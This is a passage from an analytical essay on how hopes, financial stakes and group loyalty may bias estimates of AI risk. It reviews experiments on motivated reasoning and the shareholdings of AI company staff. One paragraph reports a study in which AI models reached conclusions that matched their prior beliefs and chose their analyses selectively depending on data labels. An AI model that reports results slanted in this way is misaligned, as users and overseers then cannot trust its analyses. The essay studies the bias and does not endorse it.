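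The experiments support only half of this account. Bias grew with ambiguity in all four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. In Mayraz's experiment, the gap between farmers and bakers was £635 for the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 for the others. But raising the top accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap. Engelmann and colleagues raised their accuracy bonus by as much as 200 times, which reduced bias only among people who were motivated by it to gather better evidence. Larger losses made people more anxious but had no significant effect on their bias.

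Engelmann and colleagues propose that self-deception may be largely automatic, taking no effort up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is. If so, responsibility alone does not protect against bias, and a chief executive whose mistake could be disastrous may be as biased as a bystander unless she uses her position to get better evidence. Larger stakes also need not produce more bias, although nobody has tested this with stakes as large as those in AI.

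### Bracing and anxiety

People also brace themselves for bad news to avoid disappointment, which would raise their estimate of a bad outcome. In a study by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who reported habits such as starting out expecting the worst showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded people who had struggled with the instructions. Bracing makes little sense for extinction, since nobody would survive to be disappointed. It makes more sense for smaller fears, such as losing a career to AI. It could also make transhumanists too pessimistic about a cure for ageing if they have seen earlier promises fail.

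Anxiety can also raise estimates of risk. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had just read an account of a tragic death gave higher estimates for many other dangers, even unrelated ones. This is compatible with the shock experiments, because people waiting for a shock could relieve their anxiety by deciding that the pattern was safe, whereas readers upset by a stranger's death could not relieve theirs by lowering their estimate of some other risk. A campaigner who spends her days reading about disasters may therefore overestimate the danger from AI, while her dread of AI itself pushes her estimate down. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

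Gloom does not make people much more accurate either. Some psychologists have argued that depressed people see the world more realistically, but *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis, found almost no such advantage (0.03 standard deviations) in studies that compared people's judgments with an objective standard. A pessimist therefore deserves no extra credit for rejecting a comforting belief.

### Unbiased people who look biased

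Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns hopes at random, and a person with no wish about the outcome can behave exactly like a wishful thinker. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI model is hiding dangerous abilities, and a campaigner thinks there is a 60% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that a test for them is sound. A sound test always gives the right answer, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. Both people are Bayesians, meaning that they revise their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability.

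| | Engineer | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is hiding abilities, before the test | 5% | 60% |
| The same chance, after an alarming result | 14% | 82% |
| Chance that the test is sound, before the result | 50% | 50% |
| The same chance, after an alarming result | 9% | 55% |
| The same chance, after a reassuring result | 66% | 44% |

An alarming result is three times as likely if the model is hiding something (75% against 25%), so both people triple their odds that it is. But they disagree about the test. The engineer reasons that a surprising alarm is more likely to come from a bad test, so she trusts the test if it clears the model and dismisses it if it doesn't. This looks like a double standard, but it follows from her reasoning.

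Suppose another engineer would have started at 20%, but her wish for the model to be safe has already lowered her estimate to 5%. She would answer every question in the table as the first engineer does. In Mayraz's model, a wish always multiplies the odds by an amount that depends on the person's optimism and on how much she has at stake, just as a different prior belief would. Little's proof about unbiased reasoners is a more general version of the same point.

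James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a similar objection in 2019 to research on beliefs about climate change, arguing that people who reject a report may want the truth but distrust its source. In 2020 Ben Tappin and colleagues added that when experimenters vary whether news suits a political party, they usually also vary whether it fits what the party's supporters already believed. Researchers can measure beliefs and wishes separately, and they can also assign the wishes at random, as Engelmann and colleagues did.

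For *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for children than day care. Half of them planned to use day care anyway, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. Everyone read about two invented studies with different methods, one favouring home care and the other day care. On a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior), the average rating fell from 7.72 to 4.89 among those planning to use day care, but only from 7.89 to 7.17 among those planning to use home care.

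Bayesian updating could explain part of this result. The two groups started with similar average beliefs, but the researchers did not report how sure participants were, and people who hold a belief less firmly will change it more when they see mixed evidence. However, those planning to use day care also rated a method more highly when it favoured day care. A Bayesian who believed in home care would have rated the method more highly when it favoured home care. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wishes affect judgment, but it had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of how much.

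When researchers know the true frequency of an event, they can also compare it with people's average belief. In the shock experiment, half the patterns were dangerous, so a Bayesian's average belief that a pattern was dangerous should have been 50%. The participants' average was 48.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. Researchers can't run this test on AI forecasters, because nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe.

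*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) proposes examining how people reach a conclusion, including whether they search harder or change methods when the evidence contradicts their view. Yang gave four AI models identical data with different labels. The models were more likely to conclude that something caused throat cancer when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled COVID-19 vaccination, which matched their prior beliefs. Some also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label, though this was less clear in tasks about elections and war. The models did not stand to gain or lose money or years of life from the answers. Prior beliefs may therefore be enough to produce a selective search, so a selective search in a laboratory's safety report would not show that its writers were protecting a stake.

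Hutmacher and colleagues list three questions that psychologists have yet to settle: what triggers motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce it, and how to distinguish it from other causes of bias. One view is that a threat to a person's identity triggers it. A coffee drinker who dismisses bad news about coffee may be protecting her self-image more than her habit. If that is right, someone who has built her life around AI, for or against, would be more biased than an investor with as much to lose. But identity can't be the whole explanation, because motivated reasoning also affects how people judge the tilt of a striped pattern, which has no bearing on their identity. Psychologists also disagree about whether to measure a specific attitude, such as distrust of AI companies, or the worldview behind it. A worldview can explain a person's opinions on many subjects, but people who share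 one often disagree about a particular risk.

### A plausible range

The table below converts the results into changes in odds where the data allow. Most of the experiments compared people with opposite wishes. If the two wishes are equally strong, the effect of one is the square root of the ratio between the two odds. For example, accuracies of 78.1% and 69.8% correspond to odds of 3.6 and 2.3. Their ratio is about 1.5, so a single wish multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The figures for darts assume that people would otherwise have said 50%.

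| Judgment | Opposite wishes compared | One wish compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of drawing a card | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of winning at darts | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Naming a pattern under threat, average of four experiments | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Naming a pattern under threat, experiment with the largest effect | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Yes-or-no prediction about a card | 2.3 | 1.5 |

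Only the card and darts probabilities in the first two rows are the same kind of judgment as a risk estimate. The other rows show effects on choices, which may be larger than the effects on numerical estimates.

On the other hand, each experiment measured single, quick judgments, while a risk estimate often combines several. In the earlier example, six steps to disaster at 60% each gave a total of about 5%. If a wish lowers the odds of every step by a factor of 1.2, the total falls to 3%, and the overall odds fall by a factor of 1.6. With a factor of 1.5, the total falls to 1.6%, and the overall odds fall by a factor of about 3. A fear that raised the odds of every step by the same factors would raise the total to 7% or 11%. No experiment has tested whether biases build up like this.

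A reasonable guess is that wishing alone, without the influence of pay or colleagues, changes the odds a person assigns by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. It may have no effect, and a factor of 3 is a generous upper limit. Without the wish, someone who estimated 10% would have estimated between about 6% and 15%, or between 4% and 25% at the limit. The direction of the effect needs separate evidence in each case, because people responded differently to losses and gains.

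Even the upper limit of this effect is small compared with the disagreement about AI. Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 2% and a campaigner puts it at 80%, and wishes have lowered the engineer's odds by a factor of 3 and raised the campaigner's by the same factor. Correcting for both would give 6% and 57%, so most of their disagreement would have to come from something else.

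## Estimating the effect of money

Money could bias a risk estimate more than simply wanting a particular outcome does, because people with money at stake usually also have an employer and a job that partly consists of arguing for one side. The sums in AI are also far larger than any that psychologists have offered in experiments.

### Fortunes in AI companies

In May 2026 Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion. He had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Elon Musk, an early donor, had sued him and accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

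The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that the lawyer asked Brockman about a 2017 line in his private journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for a for-profit company or break with him, and that with a billion dollars he would have felt "good" either way. The lawyer asked why he had not given the other $29 billion of his stake to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Brockman said that the people who stayed had built its value with "blood, sweat and tears", and the judge remarked that he hadn't really answered. Brockman also testified that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026).

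Outsiders seldom see a record of what someone wanted before the money arrived. In the entries that Roytburg (2026) quotes in *Musk vs. Altman*, Brockman worried that Musk's terms would ruin both "the economics" and the founders' "ability to choose", so he was motivated by both money and control. But those entries contain no estimate of the danger from AI, so they can't show that money changed his estimate. Brockman's reply also suggests that dollars are a poor measure of a stake. If he would have been content with $1 billion, he has less reason to protect the next $29 billion than he had to pursue the first billion.

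Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price its staff held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Holdings varied widely. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $4.5 million on paper.

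Most of this wealth will depend on the share price for some time. Ordinary staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, reports that each of the seven founders sold shares worth about $280 million, or 1.4% of a holding worth about $20 billion. The founders would lose the most from a costly safety decision, and they also have the most say in it because together they control 50.1% of the votes.

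Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes one candidate who admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off some people who care mainly about money. But most candidates can guess which answer the company prefers, and a recruit who answers sincerely may feel differently after the shares have risen for four years.

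### Money that holders mean to give away

Many of these shareholders plan to give much of their wealth to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a scheme in which the company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that these pledges, the company's matching shares and a new charitable fund were together worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95. At $83 they would be worth about $136 billion. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price, but Anthropic's filing describes these promises as revocable.

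Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's private stake in her company but can increase the total stake she cares about. Suppose a long-serving employee owns 1,000 shares and pledges half of them, and the company adds 1,500. Charities will receive 2,000 shares and she will keep 500. If the price falls by $10, she loses $5,000 instead of $10,000, but her charities lose $20,000. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own comfort, she now has a larger stake in the price than before she pledged, so her generosity doesn't make her estimate of the risk more impartial.

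Donation pledges also give a financial stake to people who own no shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes non-profits in fields from global health to animal welfare preparing for donations from Anthropic employees, most of which can't begin until spring 2027. Few of these groups publish estimates of AI risk, but safety organisations do, and some of them hope for money from the same employees, many of whom share their concerns. Anthropic itself has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

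A safety group that expects such gifts benefits when Anthropic's shares rise, so it might criticise Anthropic too gently or save its harshest criticism for OpenAI. It also has to persuade donors that AI is dangerous, which could raise its estimate of the overall risk. The direction of any bias therefore depends on whether the group is judging AI as a whole or a particular company.

### What pessimists stand to gain

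Most people who warn about AI for a living depend on salaries, often paid from grants by a few donors. A research charity that found the risk to be negligible would struggle to raise money for more research. Its staff might earn $150,000 a year, far less than $44 million in shares, but someone with few savings may depend on that salary completely. Selection also plays a part, because donors who worry about AI tend to fund applicants who share the worry.

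A group's funding affects how much it needs the public to be afraid. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency, which the institute valued at about $665 million. Two years later the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. An organisation with that much in reserve doesn't need to keep donors as alarmed as one that must raise its whole budget every year.

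Some pessimists also profit from AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to groups that warn about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk as presenting himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety. He owned a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a rival, though someone can sincerely warn about a competitor and also benefit financially from the warning.

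Books bring in less. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller and would probably have sold fewer copies with a milder title. At $4 a copy, royalties on 100,000 copies would come to $400,000, from which an agent would usually take a share. Most authors gain more indirectly, through speaking invitations and donations to their organisations.

Investment funds can earn much more from a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay series that AI could match human experts by about 2027 and that governments and companies were unprepared for the dangers. He then started an investment fund named after the essays, *Situational Awareness*, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by the following year. The fund gains if AI advances quickly, and gains sooner if other investors come to expect this, but it gains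 nothing from extinction. Such a stake could make someone predict powerful AI too early, which would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a given date, without making them think any particular system is more dangerous. The belief may also have come before the stake, since people who expect fast progress have an obvious reason to buy shares in chipmakers.

Other pessimists have been willing to give up money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this put at risk shares he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his warnings. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, and someone who has risked that much may find it painful to conclude later that the danger was small.

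### When chance decides who pays

People choose their jobs based partly on what they already believe, so the clearest evidence of how money affects judgment comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a side.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with a mock lawsuit. They divided 98 business students into pairs, in which one student played a plaintiff claiming $100,000 after a road accident and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, they guessed how much a judge had awarded based on the same evidence, and they earned money or marks towards their grade if they came close. In the 26 pairs who had no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560.

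This is evidence of bias, because students were assigned to sides at random, which rules out selection, and would have lowered their own reward by giving a guess they didn't believe. The gap was also large, at about 1.5 standard deviations going by the figures, compared with an average of 0.20 in the experiments on darts and quizzes. One likely reason is that the students had a long, ambiguous file to interpret and were about to argue over it, whereas people watching a darts match had little to interpret.

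*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes from a series of such experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. In one of them, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 when students knew their side from the start, and by about $6,900 when they learned it after reading the file. If judgments of AI risk work the same way, an engineer who studied the arguments about catastrophe before joining a laboratory should be less biased than one who first read them as an employee. Likewise, a campaigner should be more biased if he first read the arguments in material from the group that now pays him.

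Like a dispute over AI risk, the lawsuit had a lot of ambiguous evidence and two opposed sides. But the students played their parts for less than a day and had only a little money or a few marks at stake. They were also about to negotiate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of having a case to argue. The bias may be smaller for the many AI researchers who never have to argue for their employer, and larger for a company's lobbyist or a campaign's spokesman.

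Professionals whose duty is to be impartial show a similar effect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

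The auditors in this experiment had no real client to please, so strategy is unlikely to explain the difference. They also had reasons to be on guard, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and a similar difference in how they valued the companies' accounts was not significant. The result applies most directly to outside testers whom an AI company pays to examine its models. It also applies to testers whom a campaign group hires to find dangers, because that client has a preferred answer too.

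In the same paper, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people can put a paid role aside. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned extra money if it was close to the valuation of a neutral panel of experts. Their valuations still favoured the side they had advised, which suggests that they believed what they had argued. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. So an engineer who says she never thinks about her shares at work may well be telling the truth, but the shares may still influence her.

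### When people choose their sponsors

Differences are often much larger outside the laboratory, but harder to interpret. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, date and whether it was peer reviewed, the odds of concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were still 88 times as high for authors with industry ties.

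Bias in the authors' private beliefs may explain little of that factor. Tobacco companies could search among thousands of scientists for the few who already doubted the danger, and pay others to make the best case for their products. The surveys that surprised MacCoun, in which most tobacco-funded scientists accepted that smoking causes cancer, also point to selection and strategy. The study applies well to reports that an AI company or a campaign group commissions from experts of its choice, but poorly to an ordinary employee's private opinion.

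Medicine has evidence on a milder form of sponsorship. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on drug and medical device trials in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which pools medical research. Compared with other trials, those paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to have favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on standard checks of their methods, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

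A drug company can influence the result of a well-run trial before it begins. It may strategically compare its drug with a weak rival or a low dose of a strong one, or measure the outcome most likely to improve. It may also select for testing mainly those drugs it has good reason to think will work. AI companies make similar choices when they decide which dangers to test for and how hard to try to provoke them. A sponsor who is pessimistic about AI can likewise look for the one artificial situation in which a model behaves alarmingly. In both cases, readers learn more by asking who designed the test and what they left out than by checking whether they ran it properly.

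For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic studied opinions about risk more directly, by surveying members of the Society of Toxicology, an American professional body, about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. Deliberate slanting is a weak explanation for this difference, because the respondents were answering a survey rather than addressing a client.

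Selection remains a strong explanation for the survey's results, because a student who thinks chemicals are poisoning the public is unlikely to apply to a chemical company. Industry toxicologists may also know more about how companies control exposure. But of all these studies, the survey is the closest parallel to AI, since it compared the opinions of a danger held by people with the same training but different employers. It gives a reason to expect AI researchers' risk estimates to differ by employer, though it doesn't show which group's estimates would be more accurate.

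### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks sold bonds backed by home loans, many of which later went bad. Many people assumed that the bankers had known about the danger and kept quiet for the sake of their bonuses. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) tested this by tracing how 400 managers who worked with these bonds bought and sold their own homes. They compared these managers with stock analysts and lawyers whose work had nothing to do with housing.

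Managers who expected house prices to collapse could have sold their homes and rented, or at least delayed buying. On average, the managers studied did neither, and some groups of them bought second homes or moved to larger ones during the boom. The average manager apparently believed in the boom, which is evidence against the explanation that they were feigning confidence for strategic reasons. It doesn't distinguish bias from selection, because people who trusted the housing market may have been more likely to choose that career. It does show that people throughout a profession can lose their own money by acting on the same mistaken belief they are selling to others.

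The same test would work poorly for AI, because whether laboratory staff keep their shares is weak evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is. A banker who foresaw the crash could move his money to safety, but extinction would make cash and houses as worthless as shares in an AI company. An engineer who puts the risk of extinction at 20% may therefore keep her shares, because they could still be the best investment in the other 80% of cases. She may also sell them because she has too much money in one company, or keep them because she isn't yet allowed to sell.

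Choices between spending now and saving for later are more revealing, but only for extreme estimates. Someone who is nearly certain that everybody will die by 2035 has little reason to pay into a pension that starts in 2050, but someone who puts the chance at 30% still has good reason to.

### How much to allow for money

The table gives the results as odds ratios where the numbers allow. For the lawsuit, the calculation uses each guess as a percentage of the $100,000 claim and centres the two sides on the judge's actual award, so these percentages are only roughly comparable to probabilities. The ratio for the drug trials assumes that half of the independent trials had favourable results.

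| Evidence | Groups compared | Ratio of odds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock lawsuit | Plaintiffs and defendants | 2.9 | Bias |
| Auditors | Hired by the company or by an investor | 1.5 | Bias |
| Drug and device trials | Sponsored and independent | 1.7 | Strategy and selection |
| Reviews of passive smoking | With and without industry ties | 88 | Strategy and selection |

Only the first two rows come from random assignment, so only they measure how a stake affects judgment. In the lawsuit, the effect of being on one side rather than neutral would be the square root of 2.9, or about 1.7. The auditors' figure of 1.5 already compares a client who wants approval with one who mainly wants the truth. A reasonable guess is that a paid position changes a person's odds by a factor of 1.5 to 2. This range includes the effect of simply wanting one's side to be right, so it replaces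 the earlier factor of 1.2 to 1.6. The true effect could be larger because jobs last for years, but a factor of 4 seems a generous upper limit.

If money has lowered a laboratory employee's estimate to 5%, she would otherwise have said between 7% and 10%, or 17% at most. If money has raised a paid campaigner's estimate to 60%, he would otherwise have said between 43% and 50%, or 27% at the lowest. Applying the factor of 88 to the employee's estimate would raise it from 5% to 82%, which is far too large a correction because it treats selection and strategy as bias.

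A larger fortune does not clearly justify a larger correction for bias, since larger losses did not significantly increase bias in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. An employee with $100 million in shares may be no more biased than one with $1 million, particularly if both already feel rich.

### What to record about a person's finances

Someone who wants to judge a financial stake needs more than the name of an employer. The table gives two invented examples.

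| What to record | Engineer at an AI company | Researcher at a safety charity |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to wealth | $9 million in shares, out of $10 million in all | A salary of $140,000, with savings of $50,000 |
| Vesting and other dates | Receives more shares each quarter, and can sell most of them from May | The grant that pays him ends in ten months |
| Who pays | The company | A foundation whose main donor owns AI shares |
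| What would make it fall | A long pause, a serious accident or a better rival | The donor losing interest in AI risk, or losing money |

The engineer has far more money at stake, but if she lost all her shares she would still have $1 million. If the researcher lost their job, they would have to find another within a few months. The stake is therefore worth recording as a share of the person's wealth and income, with a note on how their life would change without it. Money pledged to charity is best listed separately, with a note of any matching gift and whether the person can still withdraw the pledge.

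Employees usually earn the right to keep their shares over several years, a process called vesting. An engineer may own shares that she can't sell until a certain date, which gives her a reason to hope for good news until then. She may also have unvested shares that she will receive only if she stays, which gives her a reason not to upset her employer. Both incentives can change within a year, so an estimate of AI risk that she gave in 2024 should be compared with her finances in 2024. Similarly, a researcher who depends on research grants may feel most pressure to sound alarming when he is applying for a renewal.

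A person's employer may not be the original source of their pay. The researcher in the table works for a charity, but he depends partly on the share price of the companies he criticises. A person who owns no shares may also have a lot to lose. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in the company, but his position and influence depend on its success.

One way to judge how much a person's financial stake depends on their published estimate of AI risk is to ask what would happen if they doubled it. For most engineers, the company's share price would not move, though their manager might be annoyed. If the head of a company's safety testing doubled hers, it could delay a product and cost thousands of colleagues money, so rules on whether safety staff may hold equity matter most in her case. If a campaigner's donors would pay him just as much after he halved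 his estimate from 60% to 30%, his salary gives him little reason to prefer the higher number.

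## Estimating the effect of group membership

Most people's opinions about a public danger have almost no effect on the danger, but they can strongly affect who trusts them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, use this to explain why people still disagree about risks such as climate change when good evidence is easy to find. One voter who is wrong about the climate doesn't make the planet warmer, because her car and vote are too small to matter. But if she disagrees with everybody around her, she may lose friends, her neighbours' trust or even work. She therefore has an interest in believing what her group believes, and identity-protective cognition is the motivated reasoning that helps her do so.

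Most people who argue about AI can do little to change the risk, but disagreeing with their peers can make those relationships awkward. This applies to a programmer who takes extinction seriously when his colleagues all laugh at it, and to a campaigner who lives with other campaigners and starts to think the danger is small. Regulators and heads of laboratories have a strong reason to get the answer right because their beliefs do affect the risk, although they also have colleagues to please.

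This kind of pressure is unusual. It arises only when people treat an answer to a factual question as a sign of loyalty to their group. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans don't split into camps over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues tested their theory on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, with nine short problems. They also showed each person the results of one invented experiment and asked what the results meant. Some people saw these figures for a new skin cream:

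| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

At first glance the cream looks harmful. Among those who used it, far more people got worse than got better (223 against 75), and more people got worse with the cream than without it (223 against 107). But many more people used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between the shares who got worse:

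With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84%

Some participants saw data in which the cream helped. Others saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did harm. The rest saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, numeracy helped a great deal, and 75% of the most numerate tenth were right. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of that tenth were right, and their success depended on their politics. Conservative Republicans did better when the figures showed that a ban increased crime, and liberal Democrats did better when the figures showed that it reduced crime. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points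 more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. The gap was 45 points among people with high numeracy.

The most numerate people seem to have accepted the quick answer when they liked it and worked out the percentages when they didn't. The philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". On that view, what people want to be true affects whether they do the calculation, but not how they do it. Their conclusions would still lean towards their own side, as happens when people stop looking for evidence too early.

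### Repeating the experiment

Later studies give little support to the idea that the most capable people are the most biased, which in AI would mean the most capable engineers and safety researchers.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave 76 students at Brown University several problems each. The students' bias towards their own politics was about 25 points at both high and low numeracy, and they describe this in the abstract as a failure to replicate the original result. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected that the study was too small and its students too alike to test his finding. The main analysis covered only 55 students, and just 1% of the sample called themselves conservative. Sloman agreed that more people and more conservatives would have been better, but stood by the report. Brandt (2017), in *Key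 Insight*, sided with Kahan and concluded that the study provides little evidence for or against the original result. Brandt has helped to write guidelines for replications, though he made this argument as a guest on Kahan's website.

Larger studies have mostly failed to support the finding as well. Nurse and Grant reproduced it with 504 Australians and figures on climate change. But Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, with figures on immigration policy and found a weak political bias that did not grow with numeracy. In a 2021 replication with about 3,000 people, Persson and colleagues found no general link between numeracy and polarisation. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* also reports no consistent effect.

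Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report the most thorough test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable, and gave 2,355 Americans figures on one of five topics, such as gun control, health care or taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, and this bias was no larger among the most numerate. On gun control, the bias was smaller in the more numerate half (2 points) than in the less numerate half (19 points), although that difference could be due to chance.

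Prior beliefs could explain some of the remaining bias, so Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what people already believed about the topic. Those beliefs had an effect of about 6 points, but controlling for them reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. A short survey can't capture everything a person believes, so the true effect of group loyalty may be even smaller.

Some people also give their side's answer without believing it. In 2018 the political scientists Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered some participants money for correct answers to problems of this kind, and the bias shrank. The bias also depends on the topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no political bias among 1,114 people who judged figures on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, even though Americans were bitterly divided over all three.

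The remaining effect is a modest tendency, on some topics, for people to read figures in favour of their own side, whether or not they are good with numbers. An AI researcher's technical skill is no reason to expect her to be more or less biased.

### Reading statistics about AI

Opinions about AI can have the same effect as opinions about guns. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) adapted the experiment for members of the German public. In one version, 1,692 people compared two ways of issuing parking permits. One had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones (78% satisfied), while the other had 202 and 41 (83% satisfied), so the one with fewer satisfied applicants had the higher satisfaction rate. Some participants read that they were comparing human clerks with an AI system, and others read only that they were comparing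 municipality A with municipality B.

People's attitudes to AI made no difference when the labels didn't mention it. When the labels did, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. A further 2,464 people judged figures on self-driving cars and on forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend. The effect was about as strong for self-driving cars. For the reoffending forecasts, an unwelcome answer made people less accurate, but a welcome one didn't make them more accurate.

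The neutral labels show that the effect did not come from differences in arithmetic, but they can't rule out prior beliefs as the cause. Hemesath and Tepe also measured attitudes to AI, not friendships, and the 20 points apply only to people with the strongest attitudes. But if these attitudes can affect how people read a table about parking permits, they could also affect how people read safety test results, which leave much more room for interpretation.

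Political parties are probably the wrong groups to study in disputes about AI. Hemesath and Tepe review earlier research in which people's left-right position explained little about how strictly they wanted governments to regulate AI.

### Researchers and debaters

Professional researchers have more training than survey participants, but they also make more choices. In 2026 the economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau published an analysis of an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had already stated their own views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to report more negative ones. The difference came from how the teams set up their statistical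 models. Other researchers, who didn't know whose work they were reading, rated the methods of teams with strong views in either direction lower.

The researchers' views were not randomly assigned, so they may partly reflect what the researchers already knew about immigration. They also explain only a small part of the disagreement. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, led by Breznau, accounted for the researchers' expertise, beliefs and recorded decisions, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained. So two teams can reach opposite conclusions about an AI model from the same test data without having opposite loyalties.

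Debating competitions come closer to a clean test, because the organisers randomly assign each team a side to defend. In a 2022 study, the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed debaters at several international competitions. After preparing their speeches, the debaters gave answers to factual questions that leaned towards their assigned side, and they were more confident in its case. Neither an hour of argument with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the bias. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments.

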